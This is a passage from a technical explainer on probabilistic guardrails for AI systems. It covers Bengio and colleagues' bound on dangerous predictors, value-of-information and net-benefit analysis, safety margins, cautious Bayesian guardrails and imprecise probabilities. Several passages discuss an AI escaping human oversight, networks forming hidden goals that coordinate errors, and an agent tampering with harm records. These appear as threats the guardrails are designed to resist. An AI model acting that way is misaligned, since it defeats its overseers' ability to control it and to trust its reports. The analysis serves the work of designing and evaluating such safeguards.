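Every real network ends up above the minimum, so the Scientist AI could in principle be such a predictor. Bengio and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that this is very unlikely. They consider harms that a single mistaken prediction would probably not cause, such as an AI system escaping human oversight or one actor gaining control of vast resources. To let a plan to cause such harm succeed, a predictor would have to underestimate the risk of many steps, in ways consistent with each other and with its other answers. Bengio and colleagues argue that predictors that err in this way are rare and that training does not select for them.

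They call a predictor *dangerous* if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. The Bayesian posterior supplies the probabilities for this comparison. They then divide all possible predictors into narrow *loss bands*, each containing predictors with nearly the same training loss. Their theorem states that, at every step of training,

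probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

*R_shell* is the largest share of predictors in any loss band that are dangerous before training, when the network's weights are random. *C_bad* is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within any band. If, in each band, at most one in a billion untrained predictors is dangerous, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

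Within each band, the share of dangerous predictors before training is at most R_shell, and training multiplies that share by at most C_bad. The share after training is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell in every band. The overall share is an average over the bands, so the same bound applies to it, even if training moves predictors from one band to another. The bound is useful only if these two factors are small.

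For R_shell, Bengio and colleagues use the example of the mental-health chatbot, which would do widespread harm only after about 10,000 replies were wrongly accepted. If 1% of the predictors in a band made each error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000. They stress that this figure is an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence.

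An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument. Suppose predictors in a band can differ from the posterior in a billion independent ways, of which 10,000 matter for the harm. If the errors are equally likely to point in any direction, on average a hundred-thousandth of the total squared error falls on those 10,000. A predictor might need a share of 1% to be dangerous, and by the paper's formula, fewer than one predictor in 10^12,000,000 would reach it.

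These numbers depend on the assumption that errors occur independently. A single error, such as treating all long friendly conversations as harmless, could make a network accept all 10,000 replies. If 1% of the networks in a band made that error, R_shell would be at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors may be much more common if the harmful errors lie in "flat" directions, in which a predictor can change a great deal with little effect on its loss. An error that affects only a few rare questions has little effect on an average loss unless training gives those questions extra weight. This is one reason Bengio and colleagues require training to include a minimum share of questions about the specified harm.

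The argument that C_bad is small depends on *consequence-invariant training*, in which the training process never rewards, penalises or selects a predictor because of what its answers would cause once people use them. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results and, less obviously, choosing among saved versions of the network by how well they performed after release. Developers may add later observations to the data for a new training run, but the current run uses a fixed dataset, so it gives the predictor no reward for influencing future data.

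Training can still favour dangerous predictors by accident. Within a loss band, it may be more likely to produce networks with certain gradients or a certain curvature of the loss, and these features might be more common among dangerous predictors. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether such features help identify stand-ins for dangerous predictors among networks with the same loss. If they do, C_bad may be large.

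### Objections and replies

Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody can compute either factor in practice, but reply that the claim can still be refuted. Researchers could train many predictors from different random starting points, search for dangerous ones in each loss band, and reject a proposed value of R_shell if they find too many. But finding none would prove little. If 3,000 randomly drawn predictors from a band included no dangerous ones, the 95% upper limit on their share would be 1 in 1,000, far above the tiny values in the argument. Bengio and colleagues agree that such searches cannot certify safety, and that a positive case needs structural arguments or better ways of sampling from loss bands.

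The paper also gives a weaker result that doesn't require C_bad to be small. With enough training, the predictor approaches the posterior, so its guardrail becomes as safe as one that uses the posterior itself. This result doesn't cover a network whose training stops early. It also assumes that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe over a whole deployment, which developers would have to establish separately.

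Another objection is that a network might develop an internal process with its own goals, even though training doesn't reward them. Such a process could produce thousands of coordinated errors as easily as one. Bengio and colleagues reply that the theorem covers dangerous predictors whatever the source of their errors. If goal-directed networks are common at the start, they increase R_shell, and if training makes them more common, they increase C_bad. This reply is correct, but it doesn't show that either factor is small. Training might favour a general ability to plan because it might help a network predict people who plan. The argument then depends on whether this ability tends to come with goals that affect the network's own answers.

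The Scientist AI's design offers some further protection against hidden strategies. The system has to express its explanations as explicit statements and assign a probability to each, so a hidden strategy would either show up in those statements or make the probabilities inconsistent, which training penalises. Its designers acknowledge that a network might also hold beliefs it cannot put into words, and that the design only partly solves this problem.

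Finally, the theorem does not cover harm from a single error. If one wrongful release is enough to cause an explosion, a predictor can be dangerous without coordinating its errors, and there is no reason to expect such predictors to be rare. Bengio and colleagues address honest mistakes of this kind under their accuracy argument, and recommend conservative margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is high. Whether a single error is enough depends on how the developer defines the harm. For the guardrail that releases 9,899 harmful actions, the theorem can apply if the specified harm is "thousands of harmful releases", which takes thousands of underestimates, but not if it is "at least one harmful release", which takes only one.

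## Working out what better predictions are worth

Further training, a second predictor and another audit all cost money, so an operator has to decide which to buy. The *value of a predictor* is how much expected loss falls when decisions use its predictions, compared with the best the operator could do without it. For a guardrail, that alternative is either releasing everything or refusing everything. The *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI) is how much further expected loss would fall if the operator could resolve the remaining uncertainty, for example by knowing every outcome in advance. Ronald Howard set out this way of valuing information in *Information Value Theory* (1966).

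### The value of a predictor in the screening example

Without a predictor, releasing all million actions is better than refusing them all. About 2,495 of them would do harm, for an expected loss of 247,005 units, while refusing everything would lose 997,505. With exact probabilities, the guardrail refuses the 10,000 actions with a 20% chance of harm and the 20,000 with a chance between 1% and 1.5%, which reduces the expected loss to 52,005 units. The predictor is therefore worth 195,000 units, of which 190,000 come from refusing the actions at 20% and only 5,000 from refusing the borderline ones.

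| What the guardrail uses | Expected cost | Value compared with releasing everything |
|---|---|---|
| No predictor | 247,005 | 0 |
| Exact probabilities | 52,005 | 195,000 |
| The 40,000 borderline risks understated by 0.1 points | 52,205 | 194,800 |
| All 10,000 actions at 20% reported as below the cutoff | 242,005 | 5,000 |
| The same, with all 40,000 borderline decisions also reversed | 252,005 | −5,000 |
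| Advance knowledge of every outcome | 0 | 247,005 |

The 0.1-point understatement reduces the predictor's value by about a thousandth. Missing the clearly dangerous actions reduces it by 950 times as much, so an operator with money for only one check should make sure that the predictor recognises those actions.

In the fifth row, taking the predictor's probabilities at face value is worse than having no predictor. The guardrail still refuses 20,000 actions, but they are the ones with true probabilities between 0.5% and 1%, which it should release. An operator who knew how the predictor erred could avoid this loss by correcting its predictions or ignoring them.

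### Information that changes no decision

Information lowers the expected cost of a decision only if it might change that decision. Suppose a research project could establish whether the actions predicted to have a 20% chance of doing harm actually have a 15% or a 25% chance. The guardrail would refuse them in either case, so the answer would have no value for this guardrail. It could become valuable if the operator later revised K or L enough to move the cutoff to between 15% and 25%.

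Learning which of these actions are harmless would be useful because the guardrail could then release them. For an action with reference probability p, knowing the outcome in advance is worth the smaller of pL and (1−p)K, which is the expected loss from the better choice. That value is 0.8 units at 20%, 0.99 at the cutoff and only 0.01 for the safest actions. The human reviewer in the earlier example, at 0.9 units per case, was therefore worth using only when p was between 0.91% and 10%.

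The EVPI for the whole example is 52,005 units, and two thirds of it comes from the 40,000 borderline actions. Further training on the same evidence cannot recover any of this value, because the probabilities are already exact. To recover it, the operator would need new evidence about individual actions.

### Net benefit

Medical researchers usually express the value of a predictor as *net benefit*. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), using models that predict whether prostate cancer has spread to the seminal vesicles. At a cutoff c, with n cases,

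net benefit = (true positives)/n − (false positives)/n × c/(1−c).

A true positive is a treated patient who has the disease, and a false positive is a treated patient who does not. For a guardrail, a true positive is a refused action that would have done harm, and a false positive is a refused action that would not have. Because c/(1−c) = K/L, the formula counts each needless refusal as K/L of a prevented harm, and researchers who know c don't need to estimate K and L separately.

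With exact probabilities, the guardrail refuses 2,250 harmful actions and 27,750 harmless ones. Refusing the harmless ones counts as 27,750/99, or about 280 harms, leaving a net 1,970 prevented harms per million actions. Multiplying by L = 99 gives 195,000 units again. Net benefit is thus the predictor's value per case compared with treating nobody, measured in units of L.

A *decision curve* plots a model's net benefit against the cutoff, alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating nobody (always zero). The model is useful at the cutoffs where its curve lies above both.

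*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) objects that a perfect classifier's net benefit depends on how common the outcome is, instead of always being 1. In the screening example, it would be only 0.0025. Dividing by that maximum gives the exact predictor a score of 79%. But *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reports decision scientists' reply that the outcome's frequency is an important part of a model's usefulness. Someone deciding how much to pay for a predictor needs the original net benefit, because preventing 79% of a very rare harm may be worth little.

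### When a predictor is worse than none

*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that a model beats treating nobody exactly when the event rate among the patients it selects for treatment is above the cutoff. It beats treating everyone exactly when the rate among the patients it leaves untreated is below the cutoff. The predictor in the fifth row of the table fails the first condition, because only 0.75% of the actions it makes the guardrail refuse are harmful. Only 0.24% of the released actions are harmful, so it meets the second condition and is still far better than refusing everything.

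Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) proved in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* that a calibrated predictor does at least as well on average as both defaults. Hoessly adds that calibration is not necessary for this. The predictor that halves every probability is badly calibrated but is still worth 190,000 units at a cutoff of 1%.

The same predictor can make decisions worse at another cutoff. If a harmful release were bad enough to put the cutoff at 0.008%, the guardrail should refuse everything, but the halved predictions would lead it to release the 950,000 actions at 0.01%. A predictor that doubles every probability can make the guardrail refuse too much. With a cutoff of 25%, the guardrail should release everything, but it would refuse the actions at 20%. It would then block 8,000 harmless actions to stop 2,000 harmful ones, even though blocking a harmless action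 is a third as bad as releasing a harmful one.

Van Calster and Vickers (2015) studied this pattern in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*. They simulated groups of 500,000 patients, calculated each patient's true risk, and distorted the risks in four ways. In their main case, 20% of patients have the disease, and the model gives a higher risk to a patient with the disease than to one without it 76% of the time. The table shows the net benefit in this case when the distortion is a shift of 1 in log-odds, which turns a risk of 20% into 40% or 8%.

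| Cutoff | Accurate risks | Overestimated | Underestimated | Best default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.6 | 11.7 | 10.3 | 11.1 (treat everyone) |
| 20% | 7.7 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0 (either) |
| 50% | 1.4 | −4.1 | 0.4 | 0 (treat nobody) |

*Net true positives per 100 patients*

The overall event rate was 20%. Models that overestimated risk did worse than treating nobody at some cutoffs above that rate, and models that underestimated it did worse than treating everyone at some cutoffs below. At a cutoff of 20%, each distortion lost 2.8 true positives per 100 patients, but the distorted models were still useful because an accurate model is so much better there than treating everyone or nobody.

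The other two distortions made the predicted risks too extreme or too moderate. Models with too-extreme risks understated low risks and overstated high ones, so they could do harm on both sides of the event rate. Models with too-moderate risks lost net benefit but never became harmful. All four distortions did less damage when the model was better at distinguishing patients with the disease from those without it.

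A low cutoff therefore does not by itself make underestimation the main danger. In the screening example, the 1% cutoff is about four times the overall rate of harm, so the default is to release everything. A predictor that only understates risks can make the guardrail release too many actions, but it cannot do worse than that default as long as every action the guardrail still refuses has a true risk above the cutoff. The predictor can have negative value only if it also causes needless refusals.

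Real models show the same pattern. Van Calster and Vickers cite a validation of a British version of the Framingham heart-risk score, in which 6.6% of women and 8.7% of men developed the disease. The score overestimated risk and was harmful at cutoffs of about 20% and above. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) tested a model on a different survey population from the one used to train it. The model's net benefit was positive at cutoffs from 10% to about 18% and negative above that, which the paper attributes to overestimated risks.

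### What recalibration is worth

*Recalibration* replaces each prediction with the frequency of the event among cases that received similar predictions. It requires outcomes from the new population but no new model, so it is often the easiest improvement to make.

After chemotherapy for testicular cancer, surgeons often remove the remaining lymph nodes, although this brings no benefit if the tissue is benign. Van Calster and Vickers describe a model, developed on 150 patients in Norway, that predicts the chance that the tissue is benign. Its predictions were too extreme for 315 patients in Indiana. It was worse than classifying everyone as benign at cutoffs up to 15%, and worse than classifying nobody as benign at cutoffs from 65% to 90%. After Van Calster and Vickers recalibrated the model, it was no longer worse than either default. However, they recalibrated it on the same Indiana patients,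 so the improvement might be smaller for new ones.

To find out what recalibration could achieve, Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, propose drawing a second decision curve. At each cutoff, one keeps the costs fixed but applies whichever threshold on the model's scores gives the highest net benefit. The gap between this curve and the ordinary one is the most that recalibration could add without changing the order of the predictions. (Calibration Decision Loss measures a similar gap for the worst-affected user instead of at each cutoff.)

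Recalibration can recover most of the loss from one predictor and none from another, even when the two losses are equal. Suppose one predictor reports 0.1% for all 10,000 actions whose true probability is 20%, and another reports 0.01%. Both give exact probabilities for all other actions, and each is worth only 5,000 units. With the first, the operator can refuse every action with a prediction of 0.1% or more. This needlessly blocks 20,000 borderline actions but recovers 185,000 of the 190,000 units lost. Recalibration recovers nothing with the second, because it gives the dangerous actions the same prediction as the 950,000 safe ones.

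### Comparing predictors over a range of cutoffs

One predictor may be better at a cutoff of 1% and another at 3%. An operator who isn't sure which cutoff to use, or who serves users with different ones, then has to combine the results, and researchers disagree about how.

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers argued in 2017 that the Brier score is a poor guide for doctors because it averages over cutoffs that no doctor would consider. Flores and colleagues accept the criticism but think the score should instead average over a narrower range, as in their breast cancer comparison. To score predictions for cutoffs from a to b, they raise every prediction below a to a and lower every prediction above b to b. They then calculate the Brier score and subtract the score a perfect forecaster would get after the same adjustment. Dividing the result by b−a gives the average loss over the range, apart from a constant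 factor. With a range of 0.5% to 2%, predictions of 20% and 30% both count as 2%, so the difference between them no longer affects the score. When Flores and colleagues repeated the 2017 analysis, the new score ranked the models in much the same order as net benefit at a cutoff of 5%.

Few machine-learning researchers evaluate predictors in this way. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. At two of the three, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy, which is appropriate only if a false positive and a false negative are equally bad.

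Averaging net benefit itself is harder to justify. Millard and colleagues show that net benefit and the Brier score's loss always rank the same model higher at any one cutoff. Between cutoffs, though, net benefit holds the harm of a missed case constant, while the Brier score holds constant the sum of that harm and the harm of a false positive. Either assumption can be wrong. In prostate screening, for example, younger men have lower cutoffs partly because they would lose more years of life if doctors missed a cancer, so the harm of a missed case is not constant.

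The difference between averaging net benefit and averaging the Brier loss depends on the range of cutoffs. From 5% to 20%, net benefit gives the highest cutoff 19% more weight relative to the lowest than the Brier loss does. From 0.1% to 1%, the difference is less than 1%. But with both methods, as with log loss, a lower cutoff means that needless refusals count for less. If the cutoff is low because the harm would be worse, losses at 0.1% should get ten times as much weight, relative to those at 1%, as either average gives them. A guardrail's operator therefore has to decide why the cutoff is uncertain before averaging. So do developers who train on such an average. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026), for example, presents a method for building simple scores that maximise a weighted sum of net benefits over cutoffs the user chooses.

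### Whether to buy more data

An operator can test a predictor on more cases before adopting it. The *expected value of sample information* (EVSI) is the expected fall in cost from deciding after seeing a sample of a given size instead of deciding now.

*Value-of-Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) begins with an infinitely large study. Its example is a model, developed on 17,796 patients outside the United States, that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. Doctors might treat patients more aggressively if their risk is above 2%. In a sample of 500 American patients, the model's net benefit was 0.0692, compared with 0.0672 for treating everyone, a gain of two true positives per 1,000 patients.

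The 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.0050 to 0.0055, so the gain would not be significant by a conventional test. Sadatsafavi and colleagues argue that doctors should still use the model, because it has the highest expected net benefit, and that the uncertainty matters only for deciding whether to do more research. To measure that uncertainty, they resampled the 500 patients 10,000 times. Treating everyone had the highest net benefit in 24.1% of the resamples. Choosing the best policy in each resample would have given an average net benefit of 0.0699, against 0.0694 for always using the model, so the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) was 0.0005. Perfect information here means knowing which policy is best on average, not which patients will die. Over the 800,000 heart attacks in the United States each year, this EVPI is equivalent to 400 more true positives or 19,600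 fewer unnecessary treatments.

A real study provides only part of this. Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation*, estimate how much by simulation:

1. Draw a plausible true performance for the model from the current evidence.
2. Simulate the results of the proposed study.
3. Choose the policy that looks best given the old and new data together.
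4. Record the true net benefit of that policy.

They repeat this many times, average the results and subtract the expected net benefit of the policy that looks best now. At the 2% cutoff, validating the heart-attack model on 1,000 more patients would be worth 806 true positives a year, out of a possible 1,004. Going beyond 4,000 patients would add little. At cutoffs of 5% and 10% the EVPI was zero, so no study of any size would have been worth doing for those decisions.

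The possible gain of 1,004 is two and a half times the earlier estimate of 400, although both papers used 500 American patients from the same trial. The main reason appears to be that the later calculation started from a flat prior, which in effect adds two imaginary deaths to the sample, one of which the model failed to predict. The sample contained only 43 deaths, so this shrinks the model's expected advantage over treating everyone from 0.0020 to about 0.0002. The choice between the two becomes much less clear, which makes more data more valuable. An operator should therefore repeat the calculation with several reasonable priors.

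Choosing a policy can take much less data than measuring calibration precisely. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) found this for a model of deterioration in COVID-19 patients, in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*. They also give a rule for the best sample size, which is the N that maximises

(number of future decisions) × (EVSI per decision) − (cost per case) × N.

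We can apply this to an audit of the guardrail. The 20,000 released actions with predictions between 0.5% and 1% have an average prediction of 0.75%. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 10% chance that the true frequency of harm among them is 1.25%, and otherwise trusts the prediction. Without more information, releasing them all is the better choice. If the true frequency is 1.25%, refusing them would save 0.25 units each, or 5,000 units per million proposals. There is a 10% chance of that saving, so perfect information is worth 500 units per million proposals.

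In an audit of 3,200 outcomes, the operator would expect about 24 harms if the predictions are right and 40 if they are too low. The best rule is to start refusing these actions only if the audit finds at least 36 harms. This rule detects the error about 76% of the time and gives a false alarm about 1.3% of the time, so the audit is worth about 320 units per million proposals. If each outcome costs half a unit to check, the audit costs 1,600 units and pays for itself once the guardrail is applied to more than five million further proposals. If the operator thought the error had only a 1% chance, even perfect information would be worth only 50 units per million proposals, and the audit would need at least 32 million proposals to pay for itself.

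## Choosing a safety margin or a range of probabilities

An operator can allow for an error that is too small to be worth testing for. If no distortion exceeds δ, the guardrail makes no wrongful releases as long as it releases an action only when

q < c − δ.

The gap δ is a *safety margin*. With a margin of 0.1 percentage points in the screening example, the guardrail refuses every action with a predicted risk of 0.9% or more. If the predictor is exact, the guardrail refuses 4,000 more actions than it should. Each extra refusal is worse than a release by 0.05 units on average, for a total of 200 units. If the predictor instead understates the risks around the cutoff by 0.1 percentage points, the margin saves 200 units.

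| Margin (percentage points) | Additional refusals with an exact predictor | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4,000 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 8,000 | 800 |
| 0.5 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.9 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| 1.0 | 970,000 | 945,500 |

Widening the margin from 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points blocks no additional actions, because no action has a probability between 0.01% and 0.5%. Widening it to 1 point also blocks the 950,000 safest actions. An operator should therefore look at how the predictions are distributed before choosing a margin.

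A safety margin increases losses if the predictor already overstates risks. If it overstates risks near the cutoff by 0.1 points, the guardrail needlessly refuses 4,000 actions without a margin, for a loss of 200 units. Adding a margin of 0.1 points raises this to 8,000 actions and a loss of 800 units.

The margin also shouldn't depend on how severe the harm would be, because L already includes that. An operator who adds the margin because a loss of 99 units is frightening counts the severity twice, since the resulting cutoff of 0.9% is correct for L = 110.

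### Errors larger than the margin

In practice, no developer can promise that every distortion is below δ. In their 2026 paper on the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues give a version of the rule that allows exceptions. Suppose q and p differ by at most δ, except with a small probability β over the queries the system receives. Then a prediction below c − δ means that p is below c, except with probability β.

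The guarantee does not limit the size of the error in the exceptional cases. If β is 1%, about 10,000 of the million actions can be exceptions, and the screening example contains exactly 10,000 actions with a 20% probability of harm. A predictor could therefore misjudge nearly all the dangerous actions and still meet the guarantee, with a regret of almost 190,000 units.

Widening the margin is an inefficient way to catch rare large errors. To refuse the ten hidden actions that the predictor puts at 0.1%, the operator would need a margin of 0.9 percentage points, which loses 5,000 units and saves 190. It makes more sense to choose the margin for ordinary errors and look for the rare large ones in other ways, such as with a second predictor.

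The refusal rule in log-odds needs a wider margin because it compares two estimates. If each can be wrong by up to 0.2, their difference can be wrong by up to 0.4, so the developer has to lower a limit of 0.69 to 0.29. A released answer can then raise the estimated odds of harm by at most about a third, whereas the original limit allowed them to double. A developer who can show that the two estimates share most of their error can use a smaller margin, because shared errors cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other.

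### Counting needless refusals too

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a margin for an operator who wants the lowest expected loss. Suppose a group of actions all have a predicted probability of 0.95%, but the true probability is 0.85% for half of them and 1.05% for the other half. If nothing distinguishes the two halves, the guardrail should release all the actions, because their average risk is 0.95%, which is below the cutoff.

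A safety margin is worthwhile if the average true probability is higher than the prediction, and a few large errors can be enough to raise it. Among 1,000 actions with a predicted probability of 0.9%, six with a true probability of 20% raise the average above 1%, even if the other 994 predictions are correct.

Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, consider an operator who knows only that the calibration error is at most δ at every prediction, and look for the cutoff with the smallest worst-case regret relative to the best fixed cutoff for the same predictor. The worst case is a predictor that gives every action the same prediction q. The true frequency of harm could be as high as q + δ, so the regret from releasing the actions could be (K+L)(q + δ − c) per action. It could also be as low as q − δ, so the regret from refusing them could be (K+L)(c − q + δ) per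 action. These amounts are equal when q = c, so the best cutoff is c, with no margin.

If δ is larger than c, the best cutoff falls to 2c − δ, because a frequency cannot be negative and the excess loss from refusing is therefore at most (K+L)c. If c is 1%, the cutoff should stay at 1% when errors can be as large as 1 percentage point, fall to 0.5% when they can be as large as 1.5 points, and reach zero at 2 points, when the guardrail refuses everything. If the operator knows only the average calibration error, the best cutoff is almost zero once that average exceeds about 1.01 points, since some predictions could be much further off than the average.

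This result differs from the rule q < c − δ because that rule guards only against wrongful releases. If errors in the screening example can reach 0.1 points in either direction, the largest possible regret is 400 units without a margin and 800 with one. At a cutoff of 1%, an operator therefore needs a specific reason for a margin of this size, such as evidence that the predictor usually understates risk or a legal limit on the risk of any released action.

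Rothblum and Yona tested their cutoffs on 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injuries, using a model that predicted death within six months. The stricter cutoffs helped when they trained the model on only a fifth of the data. When they used more training data, cutoffs set for a large calibration error removed much of the model's benefit.

### Unequal margins

A predictor may be more reliable for some kinds of action than for others. Suppose that 36,000 of the 40,000 borderline actions are routine file operations, with errors of at most 0.02 points, and the other 4,000 involve chemistry, with errors of up to 0.4 points. If the predictions are exact, a single margin of 0.4 points results in a loss of 3,200 units. Separate margins of 0.02 and 0.4 points give the same protection and reduce the loss to about 330 units.

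To use separate margins, the operator must be able to tell the groups apart before deciding and have enough outcomes from each group to estimate the prediction errors for it. Rothblum and Yona, for example, trained a model without information on which patients had suffered from a lack of oxygen. The model was much less well calibrated for those patients, and at some cutoffs it was worse for them than having no model. A stricter cutoff, which allowed for an average calibration error of 20 percentage points, effectively removed this harm.

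Users with different cutoffs may also need different margins in percentage points. If errors have a typical size in log-odds, the margin can be set in log-odds too. A margin of 0.2 then lowers a 1% cutoff to 0.82% and a 20% cutoff to 17%.

### The cautious Bayesian guardrail

Another approach is to be more cautious about an action when the plausible theories disagree more about it. The Scientist AI averages its theories' predictions, whereas *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging each action by the plausible theory that gives it the highest probability of harm. The paper compares this to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. The majority may outvote that member, but the committee's highest estimate cannot be lower than the correct one.

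To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them by posterior weight. A theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction κ of the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. Suppose three theories assess the same action:

| Weight of the theory | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% |
| 9.9% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 30% |

The average is about 0.17%, which is below the 1% cutoff, so a guardrail that uses the average allows the action. With κ = 1%, the cautious guardrail excludes the last theory and also allows the action. With κ = 0.1%, that theory counts as plausible, so the cautious guardrail blocks the action.

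Let w be the prior weight of the true theory and η the chance of failure that the developer accepts. Bengio and colleagues prove that if κ < ηw, then with probability at least 1 − η, at every step and for every action,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the plausible theories.

The proof works because data generated by the true theory seldom count heavily against it. On average, the reciprocal of the theory's posterior weight never rises, so the chance that the weight ever falls to η times its starting value w is at most η. If it never falls that far, it stays above ηw, which is more than κ, and the theory always counts as plausible.

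The bound does not require independent observations, but it has other demanding assumptions. The true theory must be on a countable list and have a positive prior weight, and the guardrail must calculate the posterior exactly. The developer also has to choose κ without knowing w. If w is one in a million and η is 1%, κ must be below one in 100 million, so the guardrail can block an action because of even a very improbable theory. For independent observations from a fixed source, a simpler rule needs no κ and uses the estimate from the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. That estimate is eventually at least as high as the true probability, but the proof doesn't establish how much data that takes.

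Caution can also help if an agent might tamper with the records of harm. As long as the records are accurate, a theory of actual harm and a theory of recorded harm fit the data equally well. With a low enough κ, both remain plausible. If the theory of actual harm counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can refuse the first attempt at tampering.

### The exploding-bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a *bandit* problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. The agent had ten actions and up to 25 steps per episode. If a reward exceeded a limit, the bandit "exploded" and the episode ended, which they counted as a death. The most rewarding actions were therefore also the most dangerous. The agent began by treating all 1,024 possible reward patterns as equally probable.

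The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, with several cutoffs for the estimated probability of an explosion. An episode ended if the guardrail rejected every action.

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the true theory, which a real guardrail would not know | Almost none at low cutoffs, many at 10% | Generally higher than with averaging |
| Averages over theories | None at low cutoffs, many at higher ones | Generally lower than with the true theory |
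| Cautious rule for independent data | Few | Low |
| Cautious rule with κ | Few when κ is close to 0, many when it is close to 1 | Very low when κ is close to 0, higher as κ rises, but reduced by early deaths when both κ and the cutoff are high |

Even a guardrail that uses the true theory cannot prevent deaths at a cutoff of 10%, because an agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% risk of death, has a 93% chance of dying.

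With intermediate values of κ, the cautious guardrail performed much like the averaging guardrail, and sometimes had both more deaths and less reward. The theorem's guarantee did not apply at these settings, because it requires κ to be below each theory's prior weight, which was 1/1,024. With a high κ, the guardrail overestimated the risk of most actions but usually underestimated it for actions with a 50% chance of exploding.

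The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the cautious rule to averaging with a lower cutoff. However, its design favoured averaging, because the agent's prior matched the way the experimenters chose the true theory. A cautious rule should help most when the prior is wrong, but the experimenters did not test that case. Bengio and colleagues list limiting overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might help.

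### Sets of probabilities

The theory of *imprecise probabilities* represents a belief by a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Someone might give heads a probability of 50% for a coin known to be fair, but a range from 20% to 80% for a bent coin that nobody has tossed. Isaac Levi defended this view in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974), and Peter Walley developed it into a theory of statistics in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). Simeone recommends such sets, which engineers call *credal sets*, for agents that have limited data and no ready-made predictor.

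Suppose the evidence about an action supports any probability of harm from 0.6% to 1.8%. With the losses from the screening example, the expected cost is between 0.59 and 1.78 units for releasing the action and between 0.98 and 0.99 for refusing it. The interval contains the cutoff, so the better choice depends on which probability one uses. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for such cases:

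- The *worst-case rule* chooses the option whose highest expected cost is lowest. Here it refuses. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave it an axiomatic basis in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989).
- *Maximality*, which Walley favoured, rules out an option only if some other option is better under every probability in the set. Here it permits both.
- *E-admissibility*, Levi's rule, permits an option if it is best under at least one probability in the set. Here it also permits both.

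With only two options, maximality and E-admissibility always agree. They can differ if the guardrail can also send the action to the perfect reviewer from the earlier example, who now charges 0.992 units. At every probability, either releasing or refusing costs 0.99 units or less, so review is never the cheapest option and E-admissibility rules it out. Maximality keeps review because neither releasing nor refusing is cheaper than it throughout the interval.

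| Rule | Release or refuse | With review at 0.992 units |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Refuse | Review |
| Maximality | Either | Any of the three |
| E-admissibility | Either | Release or refuse |

The worst-case rule therefore chooses the one option that is not best under any probability in the set. Levi's rule excludes it.

If the interval is q ± δ, the worst-case rule is almost the same as a safety margin of δ. An operator following it refuses an action once the upper end is slightly above the cutoff, even if most of the interval is below it. For an interval from 0.3% to 1.2%, the operator refuses, although refusing could cost up to 0.7 units more than releasing the action, and releasing it could cost at most 0.2 units more than refusing. An operator who minimised the largest possible regret would release the action.

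### Objections to imprecise probabilities

Wide sets of probabilities can make a rule refuse every action or give no guidance. If the evidence left open any probability up to 2% for every action in the screening example, the worst-case rule would refuse them all, at four times the expected loss of releasing them all. Maximality and E-admissibility would permit either choice. Walley argues that this indecision accurately reflects the lack of evidence, which a precise probability would only hide. Levi allowed a further test to decide between the permitted options, such as choosing the one with the least bad worst outcome. A guardrail would need such a test because it cannot leave a decision open.

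Permissive rules also cause trouble when decisions come in sequence. Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) describes two bets on the same event, offered one after the other. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the second does the opposite. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But permissive rules allow someone whose probabilities for the event range from 10% to 80% to reject both, because each bet has a negative expected value at some probabilities in that range. Elga concludes that rational people need precise probabilities.

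Sarah Moss replies in *Credal Dilemmas* (2015) that, between one bet and the next, people may reasonably change their minds about which of their probabilities to act on. A guardrail's developer has a simpler option: choose one policy for the whole sequence. No sensible policy rejects both bets, because accepting both is better than rejecting both under every probability.

New evidence can also widen a set of probabilities, an effect called *dilation*. Suppose a fair coin lands out of your sight. Someone who saw it, and who knows whether an unrelated claim is true, tells you whether "the coin landed heads" and the claim match, meaning that both are true or both are false. If they match, the probability of heads now equals the probability of the claim. If you know nothing about the claim, your probability of heads has gone from exactly 50% to anything from 0 to 100%. The same happens if they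 don't match, so you know in advance that either answer will make you less certain. Roger White used a similar case to argue against imprecise probabilities in *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010).

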